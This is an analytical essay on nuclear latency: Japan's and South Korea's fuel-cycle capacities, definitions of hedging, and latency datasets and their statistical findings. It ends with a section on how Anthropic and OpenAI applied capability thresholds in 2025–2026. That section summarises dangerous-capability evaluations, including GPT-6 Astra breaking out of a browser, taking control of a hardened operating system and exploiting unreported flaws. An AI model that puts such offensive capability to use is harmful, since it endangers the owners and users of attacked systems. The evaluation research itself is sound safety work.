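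Levite and Dalton suggest asking whether the scale and sequence of a state's nuclear activities fit their stated purpose. By that test, Japan's plutonium stock looks odd. Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose and, since 2018, to reduce the total. But in 2025 it loaded none into reactors, and the total stayed at 44.4 tonnes. The ordinary explanation, that plans to use the plutonium as fuel failed, is probably correct. The government gave up on its Monju breeder reactor, and most nuclear power stations shut for years after the Fukushima accident in 2011. However, the plutonium accounts would look the same if someone in Japan were glad to keep the surplus.

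Japan's current review of its three non-nuclear principles is weaker evidence of intent to build nuclear weapons than the headlines suggest. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had long wanted to revise the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported in November that the government was considering an exception for emergencies while keeping all three principles. The exception would follow Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada's 2010 statement that the government of the day might have to let an American ship with nuclear weapons call at a port if Japan's security depended on it. A final decision was due at the end of the year.

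The proposal concerns American weapons and leaves unchanged the promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons. If anything, closer access to American weapons would reduce the need for Japanese ones. The proposal does show that the principles are a policy that a government can reinterpret. Jiji Press reported in *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles* that the proposal has met resistance, some of it inside the government. Levite and Dalton treat such domestic opposition as one possible reason Japan has never sought threshold status.

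### South Korea's secret work and open debate

Japan only studied a nuclear weapons programme, but South Korea once had one. President Park Chung-hee began it in secret in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 he told American columnists that South Korea would develop its own weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. Washington threatened to withdraw that protection if he persisted, and he gave up the French plant early in 1976.

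In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about experiments that it should have declared earlier. Scientists at a state laboratory had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. A little of the uranium reached 77 per cent, higher than the enrichment level that later caused alarm about Iran. Both amounts were tiny, and the plutonium was less than one ten-thousandth of an SQ. The IAEA called the failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern, but its Board did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. South Korea had come forward itself while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which suggests that the protocol's wider reporting rules were useful.

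South Korea today has less of what a bomb requires than Japan does, but a much louder debate:

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 44.4 tonnes, 9.9 of them at home | No stock |
| Enrichment plant | At Rokkasho | None |
| Reprocessing plant | At Rokkasho, long delayed | None |
| American consent to reprocess | Given in advance under a 1988 agreement | Needed, and under negotiation |
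| Public calls for a weapons option | Occasional, from individual politicians | Common |

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the threat from North Korea grew, South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons, and that its technology would let it do so quickly. The speed is doubtful, because South Korea has no enrichment or reprocessing plant and would have to build one first. Others, such as Seoul's mayor Oh Se-hoon, have called for nuclear latency on Japan's model. Polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans favour having nuclear weapons.

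### The talks on enrichment and reprocessing

South Korea may soon get enrichment and reprocessing plants. After a summit in October 2025, the White House said in a fact sheet that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). This support was subject to American law and to the two countries' existing nuclear agreement, under which South Korea still needs American consent. Orta (2026) reports that Seoul took the wording as a sign that American policy was shifting and quickly assembled a negotiating team.

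The negotiations have gone slowly since the first round in June 2026. A second round was due in July but still had no date at the start of October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). South Korean officials linked the delay to a separate negotiation over $350 billion of investment in the United States. A dispute over intelligence about North Korea had also strained relations. On 4 December, South Korea's ambassador in Washington expected the talks to resume soon, but they had made no progress since June (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*).

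The fact sheet also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea plans to make their fuel from imported uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less, as Cho reports in *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*. Turning that uranium into bomb material would still require centrifuges for the last tenth or so of the enrichment work, so the submarines matter more for latency if South Korea also gets an enrichment plant. They also complicate inspections, because IAEA rules allow a special arrangement that suspends normal safeguards on fuel while a submarine uses it. South Korea and the agency began technical talks on such an arrangement in October 2026. China objected that all IAEA members should agree first.

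Wi Sung-lac, South Korea's national security adviser, says that enrichment and reprocessing are purely economic and have nothing to do with a weapons option (Financial News, *Wi Sung-lac* (2025)). The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, warns that the plants would let South Korea produce weapons material while it is debating whether to have nuclear weapons. Both claims can be true, since Wi is describing the government's purpose and the Association is describing the plants' capacity, which would remain after that government left office.

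### Hedging as a strategy

The word "hedging" originally described a strategy like the one in Japan's 1969 paper. Levite (2002), in *Never Say Never Again*, defined it as a national strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years. He wanted to explain why states that gave up weapons programmes often did so slowly and incompletely, and his leading example of hedging was Japan.

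Levite and Dalton wrote in 2026 that there is little public evidence of active Japanese plans for a weapons option. Their narrow definition of latency excludes any such plan, so under it Japan looks more latent than hedging. Japan's plutonium stock did not shrink in the meantime, so the change in classification comes from how much evidence of intent the definition requires.

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes hedgers from states that are actively pursuing a weapon, and divides hedgers into three types. Technical hedgers acquire relevant skills and facilities, mostly through civilian work, without an explicit plan for weapons. Insurance hedgers keep the option of building a weapon in case an ally abandons them or a threat grows, and Narang counts Japan among these. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden in the 1950s and 1960s, go much further towards a weapon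 but hold back, usually because their leaders are divided.

Narang's types help an observer decide what to watch. If Japan is an insurance hedger, a collapse of confidence in American protection should worry its neighbours more than another tonne of plutonium. South Korea's debate also fits the insurance type, since its politicians mostly justify latency by citing doubts about the United States and fear of North Korea. But the types describe strategies, and they don't imply that a state that wants a bomb more could build one faster.

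### If two states had identical plants

Levite and Dalton make intent part of threshold status, though not consistently. Their short definition requires only the means to make a device within three to six months of a decision. Their list of necessary features adds an intention to reach the threshold, a plan for turning the capacity into weapons, and an idea of how to use the status politically. Japan may well qualify under the short definition, if "a matter of months" means six or fewer, but it doesn't under the longer list. Whitlark and Mehta, who look for a working plant, and Sagan, who asks about speed, leave intent out.

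Suppose two states have identical plants, materials and engineers, but only one wants a bomb. They are equally close to having one if "close" means the time from a decision to a weapon. If it means how soon a weapon is likely to exist, the state that wants one is closer, because it will probably decide sooner.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that a state decides to build in any given year, and *T* the time in years from decision to weapon. The chance of a weapon within two years is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^(2 − *T*). With invented values for *q*, the results are:

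| Chance of deciding, per year | Six months from decision to weapon | Three months from decision to weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 41 per cent | 46 per cent |

Halving the building time, *T*, hardly changes the forecast for either state, while the difference in intent changes it much more. This supports Levite and Dalton's observation that once Iran had reached the threshold, American assessments of the danger depended mainly on its leaders' intentions. But a government still needs *T* to know how long it would have to react after a decision to build. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal were trying to lengthen *T*.

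The model treats capacity and intent as independent, but each can affect the other. A state that can build a bomb in three months may be more tempted to do so than one that needs five years. This is the main argument against letting even a trusted ally have an enrichment plant, and it applies to South Korea. Intent can also add to capacity. A government that wants the option may quietly pay for design studies, keep a team of specialists together or plan who would do what. An assessment should count these steps as capacity because they shorten the work, but it shouldn't count a wish that nobody has acted on.

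There are good reasons to leave intent out of the definition of capability. Analysts are bad at judging intent, as Iraq showed, and leaders may disagree or change their minds. In 2023 South Korea's president talked of acquiring the bomb, and in 2025 an adviser to his successor said that the purpose of enrichment was purely economic. If intent were part of capability, South Korea would count as having moved further from a weapon between those dates, even though American policy was opening the way to the plants it lacked.

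Mixing building time with intent also makes it easy to judge friends and enemies by different standards without noticing. Ford writes that Germany is not "in any real way particularly 'close' to weaponization", although it hosts a commercial enrichment plant far larger than anything Iran has built. By enrichment capacity alone, Germany is closer than Iran was. Ford is surely right to worry less about Germany, but he does so because he trusts its government. If an assessment gave building time and the evidence about intent separately, a reader could accept his estimate of one and dispute the other.

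## Scoring every state: the nuclear latency datasets

Political scientists who ask whether latency prevents wars or provokes them can't study every country as closely as analysts have studied Japan or Iran. They need a score for each state in each year, and a rule simple enough to apply to dozens of countries. The choice of rule largely determines how many latent states there are. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost Nuclear*, compare several earlier counts with their own:

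| What makes a state latent | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Any civil nuclear programme | Up to 69 |
| Ten industrial and technical indicators | 34 |
| At least one enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 |
| Large-scale production of nuclear fuel, and no nuclear weapons | 5 |

The counts differ partly because they refer to different dates, but mostly because they use different definitions. The strictest definition excludes South Africa because its capacity was too small, although the country had once built six nuclear weapons.

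### Adding up industries

The older method looks for industries that a weapons programme could draw on. In 1984 Stephen Meyer listed what a low-technology programme would need and chose ten everyday signs that a country could supply it. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, cut these to seven and scored 192 countries up to 2002:

| What a programme needs | Evidence that a state has it |
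|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Uranium deposits, or past uranium production |
| Metallurgists | It makes steel or aluminium |
| Chemical engineers | It makes nitric or sulphuric acid |
| Explosive materials | It makes nitrogen fertiliser |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | It makes vehicles, and radios or televisions |
| Nuclear engineers | It has run a reactor for three years |
| Electricity | It can generate at least 200 megawatts |

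Each item is worth one point, whether the country makes a little steel or a great deal. Jo and Gartzke chose yes-or-no indicators because they saw no clear way to decide how much of each item was enough. They also published two versions of the total. A state loses its point when an industry closes in one version, but keeps it in the other, on the assumption that it still has the knowledge. Iraq's loss of centrifuge skill in the 1990s is an argument for the version that removes the point.

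They dropped three of Meyer's signs, including cement production, because almost any country would pass. The new totals still correlate with his at 0.987, so the three signs added very little. The correlation doesn't show that either index measures latency, since both rely on the same kind of evidence.

The seven indicators don't include a plant that can make fissile material, even though making it is the hardest part of building a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that in 2001 Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the highest possible score. They had research reactors and ordinary industry, but none could have produced the material for a weapon. Japan, with an enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium, could not have scored higher than Colombia. The index is better at estimating whether a country has the industrial base to start a programme than how close it is to finishing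 one.

### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach score states by their enrichment and reprocessing plants instead. They began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, since a state without one was very unlikely to have built anything more advanced. They included a plant in the dataset only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. To rule a country out, they wanted at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued such a plant, and 38 of the 69 met this standard.

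The 2015 article lists 241 plants in the remaining 31 countries, and a later version of the data, which also covers 1939 to 2012, lists 253. Whitlark and Mehta give 32 countries, and Fuhrmann (2024) gives 33 in *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about his book of the same name.

Several coding decisions affect what the list means. The list includes a plant once construction starts, even if the plant never works. Two enrichment methods at one site count as two plants, and so does one operation that moves to a new building. Most importantly, a small plant makes a state latent just as a large one does. About 40 per cent of the plants are laboratory facilities, usually built to show that a technology works. The dataset labels these, so researchers can exclude them.

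Fuhrmann and Tkach code a plant as covert if open sources indicate that the outside world didn't know about it at first. By that standard, 21 of the 31 countries built at least one covert plant. Some covert plants may still be missing from the dataset, and they name Iran as a country where that was possible.

The data file has separate flags for uncertainty about the plant itself, its military use and any foreign help. Algeria's only entry is a laboratory reprocessing facility at Ain Oussera, which started work in 1992. The file records it as initially secret, under IAEA safeguards, and civilian, but flags its military role as ambiguous. A yes-or-no score leaves out these details and counts Algeria as latent.

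Whether Yugoslavia counts as latent depends on whether laboratories are included. Its plants could produce only small amounts of plutonium, so it is latent by the plant count but would not be under a rule that excluded laboratories. In March 1977, one of its senior generals warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, a threat that Fuhrmann uses to open his chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. The general evidently thought a small capacity was enough to make a threat, which is a reason to count it in a study of deterrence. There is more reason to leave it out of a study of how soon Yugoslavia could have had a bomb.

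### Giving some indicators more weight

Jo and Gartzke give a radio factory and a car plant together the same weight as a reactor. Fuhrmann and Tkach's yes-or-no score depends entirely on whether a state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Anyone who builds a composite index of AI capability must also choose weights. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that existing nuclear measures assume that every indicator is equally informative and that measurement error doesn't matter. They estimate a state's "nuclear proficiency", which nobody can observe directly, from observable indicators.

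Their method, item response theory, is familiar from exams. A student's ability is hidden, but the answers reveal something about it, and a correct answer to a hard question usually reveals more than one to an easy question. A common form of the model, which the website Bayesian Statistics sets out, is

Pr(yᵢⱼ = 1) = Φ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where

- yᵢⱼ is 1 if state i has indicator j in a given year, and 0 if it doesn't;
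- θᵢ is the state's unobserved proficiency in that year;
- bⱼ is the indicator's difficulty, the proficiency at which a state has an even chance of having it;
- aⱼ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply that chance rises as proficiency increases;
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half.

Take three indicators with invented values:

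| Indicator | a | b | Chance of having it at θ = 0.5 | Chance at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes steel | 0.5 | −1 | 77% | 89% |
| Has run a reactor for three years | 1 | 0 | 69% | 93% |
| Has an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 2 | 1 | 16% | 84% |

Steel hardly distinguishes a moderately proficient state from a highly proficient one, because both probably make it. The plant distinguishes them well. To estimate θ, an analyst also has to assume how proficiency varies before looking at the evidence. NIMBLE's *Item Response Theory* describes the usual approach, which is to assume that all the abilities come from one common distribution. With a normal distribution that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, three imaginary states get these results:

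| State | Steel | Reactor | Plant | Simple total | Estimated θ (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0.28 ± 0.60 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1.10 ± 0.53 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1.40 ± 0.59 |

A and B tie if each indicator is worth one point, but B's estimate is much higher in the model. A plant would raise A's estimate by 1.12, while a steel industry would raise B's by only 0.30.

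The model produces a range of plausible values for each state instead of a single number. C has a higher estimate than B, but their ranges overlap so much that the chance that C is more proficient is only about two in three. Someone using a simple total would treat 3 as certainly greater than 2. With the ranges, a researcher testing whether proficient states fight more wars can repeat the test with many plausible values for every state and see whether the result holds.

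A computer estimates the weights and the proficiencies together from thousands of cases. The accompanying data file, Smith and Spaniel's *v_clear_df* (2018), has 8,086 rows, one for each state in each year, and 16 indicators. The indicators include Jo and Gartzke's seven industrial signs, enrichment, reprocessing, two kinds of reactor, submarines and nuclear tests. The rows for the United States show why a model should allow for misleading indicators. In 1944, a year before it exploded the first atomic bomb, the country still lacked the indicator for nuclear engineering, because nobody had yet run a reactor for three years.

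An indicator gets a high weight if it tends to appear together with the others, but nobody has a list of true building times to check the estimated weights against. If most of the indicators rise with a country's wealth, the model may partly measure wealth. Smith and Spaniel say that their estimates agree with known patterns of nuclear proficiency. This supports the broad ranking more than it supports the order of two states with similar scores.

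Weighting also can't add information that the indicators leave out. The file records reprocessing only as true or false, so a laboratory and a commercial plant would look alike. The file also has columns for exploring and pursuing nuclear weapons, and a model that used them would mix capacity with intent.

### Whether latent states face fewer disputes

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their plant count to test whether latency deters other states. They looked at pairs of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, treating one as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target, so China challenging Japan would be a separate case from Japan challenging China. They added latency to an existing statistical model of which challengers start militarised disputes.

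A latent target was nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a dispute, with the other variables in the model held at their averages. This effect remained statistically significant when the model included whether either state had an active weapons programme. Latent challengers at first looked 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the model included weapons programmes. Both percentages are relative changes in a small risk, since most pairs of states have no dispute in a given year.

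Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings preliminary and say the correlation they found may not be causal. A state might build an enrichment plant because it expects an attack, which would make latency look more dangerous than it is. But a rich country with strong allies can afford a plant more easily and has less reason to fear attack, which could make latency look safer than it is. The estimated average effect could therefore be too high or too low, and a regression can correct only for measured differences between states.

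Secret plants cause another problem, because a plant can't deter a government that doesn't know it exists. The dataset includes plants that researchers learned about only later, such as Iraq's pre-1991 enrichment plants. If a study counts such plants from the day they opened, some of the targets it treats as latent will have looked to possible attackers like states without them.

The data also contain fewer independent cases than they appear to, because only about thirty states have ever become latent and each appears in many pairs and years. Fuhrmann and Tkach's standard errors account for repeated observations of the same ordered pair, but not fully for the same latent state appearing in different pairs, such as Japan facing China and Japan facing Russia.

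### Deterrence, coercion and restraint

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal, and saw this as a reason to worry less about the deal, because the capacity it left in place would not give Iran much influence.

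The disagreement may arise because "latent" covers states that other governments see very differently. The Netherlands and Iraq in the 1980s could both count. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark argue in *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022) that latency creates uncertainty about what a state intends. If foreign governments react to the intentions they suspect, an average across latent states will depend on which states are in the sample.

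Fuhrmann builds this into his later theory. He describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might deter an attack. It can threaten to build a bomb in response, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave an opponent unsure whether it already has one. Each is harder than deterrence with a finished weapon, because the punishment would come late, would also do the latent state great harm, and may tempt an opponent to strike first. He therefore expects latency to help only when a state can make fissile material, the stakes are high, and it can convince others that it isn't racing to build a bomb.

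In one test, Fuhrmann used voting at the United Nations to measure how similar the foreign policies were within pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He used difference-in-differences to compare the change in similarity after one rival acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in comparable pairs where neither state had acquired one. This method removes any steady difference between the two groups, such as one group's rivalries always having been more bitter.

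| Type of programme | Change in the rivals' policy alignment |
|---|---|
| Restrained, with no rush to build a bomb | 8 to 12 per cent better, for at least six years |
| Racing to build a bomb | 10 to 32 per cent worse |

He reports a similar split for other outcomes. Latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises, and American allies among them eventually hosted more American troops. States racing for a bomb deterred attacks less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack. Another chapter of the book, Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024), also applies this kind of causal design to fatal military disputes.

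The design is better than a comparison of latent with non-latent states, but it assumes that the two groups of rivals would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption could fail if a new government both restrained its nuclear programme and made peace with its rival. Researchers would then credit the plant with an improvement in relations that the change of government had caused. They also have to decide which programmes were restrained, and it is easy to judge a programme restrained when they know that no bomb followed. UN votes are also a fairly indirect sign of deterrence, since two countries can vote more alike without either having been afraid to attack.

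Iran's case counts against a simple claim that latency protects a state, but does little to decide between Fuhrmann's account and Mehta and Whitlark's. Fuhrmann quotes Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as saying that once the country had mastered the fuel cycle, "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. One would expect this from Mehta and Whitlark's findings, but it is also consistent with Fuhrmann's theory, because Iran had failed to convince either attacker that it would stop short of a bomb.

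In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann kept his three conditions. He still thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are best placed to benefit, since all three can make fissile material and few if any observers think they are racing to build weapons. These conditions are in some tension, because the more others believe that Germany would build a bomb, the stronger its threat and the weaker its reassurance. A state would have to persuade others that whether it builds a bomb depends on how they behave.

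### Whether latency leads to weapons

Ten of the 31 latent states in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset went on to build nuclear weapons. Most countries that could make fissile material have therefore not built a bomb, which is a reason not to treat every enrichment plant as a weapons programme.

In many cases the decision to build a bomb came before the plant, so this proportion doesn't measure the chance that a country with a new plant will build a bomb. Jo and Gartzke date Pakistan's weapons programme from 1972, several years before it could enrich uranium. Pakistan wanted the plant because it already wanted a bomb.

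Separating plants by purpose helps only a little. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 22 of the 31 countries had built plants with a military role. All ten armed states must be among these, because the dataset counts any plant that makes material for bombs as military. So 10 of the 22 built weapons, and none of the other nine did. But if one of the nine had secretly used a civilian plant to make a bomb, the dataset would now count that country among the 22, so the record of the nine isn't evidence that civilian plants are safe.

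A better test would record what each government intended before its first plant opened, then follow countries with and without plants for several decades. Even then, it would include only ten countries that built bombs, several of them before the NPT existed.

### Using a score for one country

The datasets are useful for questions about many states at once. Fuhrmann and Tkach show that the number of operating plants peaked in 1987, at 99 plants in 22 countries, and that the number of countries with them had been roughly constant since the early 1970s. A case study of Iran would not reveal either pattern. The lists also help an analyst find comparable cases, such as other states that built a laboratory in secret and then accepted inspection.

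A yes-or-no score can miss most of what matters about a single country, including how quickly its government could build a weapon, which is Sagan's question. Under the plant rule, Iran would have scored the same in 2016, when its breakout time was about a year, as in early June 2025, when it was days or weeks. After the strikes that month put its known enrichment plants out of action, Iran might not have counted as latent at all under a rule that requires a plant in operation. The rule doesn't count stocks such as Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

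A dataset can also preserve a mistaken judgement after others have corrected it. Jo and Gartzke's codebook, from September 2006, lists Iraq as having a nuclear weapons programme from 1973 to 2002, although the Iraq Survey Group had already concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its programme after 1991. Anyone who uses the codebook to study whether weapons programmes lead to conflict will count Iraq as pursuing a bomb for eleven extra years, up to the year before the United States invaded.

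## AI developers, 2025–2026: acting on a capability they could not rule out

Scholars who score states for nuclear latency don't have to act on the scores, but AI developers do. A developer that finds its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon has promised to add safeguards, which cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate users. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such judgements between May 2025 and September 2026. In most of them, the company did not claim that its model had the dangerous capability:

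| Date | Model | Danger | Says the model has the capability | Says it can't exclude it | Acts as if the model has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biological weapons | No | Implied | Yes |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
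| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Yes | – | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological weapons | Unclear | Implied | Yes |

Tests can show that a model has a capability. A developer who says it can't be ruled out is describing how good the tests are. The developer can act as if the model has the capability without any finding, and doing so can be sensible even if the model probably lacks it.

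### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then defines levels of capability that would make such harm more likely. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger.

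| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help if connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
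| What follows | Safeguards before release | Safeguards during development as well, with a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

OpenAI can't test much of this directly, since nobody would let a novice try to make a dangerous pathogen. Its evaluators instead run automated tests of related skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. If a model reaches that score, experts can investigate further. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a model may pass some tests without being placed at that level.

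The evaluators are supposed to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model by using the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to prompt or equip the model. It doesn't estimate how far the true capability might exceed the measured score. Google DeepMind builds in a margin by setting alert levels that a model should reach before any of the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

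The companies judge the results themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews them and makes a recommendation, senior executives accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. These options don't include the answer developers have most often given, which is that they don't know whether a model has crossed the threshold but will assume it has. The closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

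### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's policy in 2025 grouped safeguards into levels. The third, the ASL-3 Standard, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic had found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the ASL-3 Standard. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined" whether the new model did. But Opus 4 had performed clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the most important tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed the standard, and applied it as a precaution. The test results meant that the reasons for clearing Sonnet 3.7 might not hold for Opus 4, but they didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

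Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was similarly careful. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that he said someone could try to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Anthropic also had a practical reason to act early. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it was not sure a model needed it, and doing so let it test and refine the safeguards before they became necessary.

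Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice as much as the threshold describes, but chose to be cautious. It had announced preparations in June, as its models approached that level.

In December 2025 OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity and to models it had not yet built. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that the company was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level, a policy that requires no finding about any model. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

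### What "treated as High" means for Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI had much more evidence about its models' biological capabilities, but its position had hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, states in one passage that OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry. A later passage describes OpenAI as "treating" Astra as High as a precaution, and adds that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. A reader who saw only the first passage would think the matter was settled. Qualifications disappeared from American estimates of North Korea's plutonium and later reappeared in much the same way.

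The evidence for the High level comes mainly from four tests of laboratory skills. OpenAI set most of the thresholds near the score of an expert who does better than 80 per cent of other experts. (The tacit-knowledge test uses the experts' most common answers instead.)

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
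| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column, by which Astra passed three tests of the four. By its unadjusted scores it passed two.

The outcome depends on the tacit-knowledge test. It has 60 questions, so the two scores imply that Astra got 38 right, refused or did not fully answer 16, and got 6 wrong. Counting those 16 as correct reduces the risk of missing a capability, but it can overstate a cautious model's knowledge. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. By that method, Astra would get 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is still above the threshold.

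So the way OpenAI counts refusals probably didn't cause a false alarm. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning that models now score too well on them for the results to be very informative. Without those two, Astra passed one test and failed one. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work, while the threshold depends on whether a novice could do the work with the model's help.

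### Astra's cyber capabilities, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

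Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the flaws were old enough that some could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

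The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

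When a model produces a working attack on a real browser, evaluators have direct proof that it can attack that browser and don't need to infer the ability from its score on related questions. This is probably why OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on cybersecurity in 25 days, while its models have remained "treated as" High in biology for more than a year. Engineers can let a model attack software on an isolated computer and then report the flaws to the software's makers, but there is no equally safe way to test whether a novice with a chatbot can make a pathogen.

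Even so, the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI had to decide how much evidence was enough for "many". In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This may be compatible with OpenAI's results, since testers can mean different things by "hardened" and allow a model different amounts of time. OpenAI was right to make the finding, because waiting until every word of the definition was beyond dispute would have defeated the threshold's purpose. It was still a judgement, and another company with the same results could have stayed at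 "cannot rule out".

OpenAI also had to decide what its own rules required next. In 2025 it had committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update its safety framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

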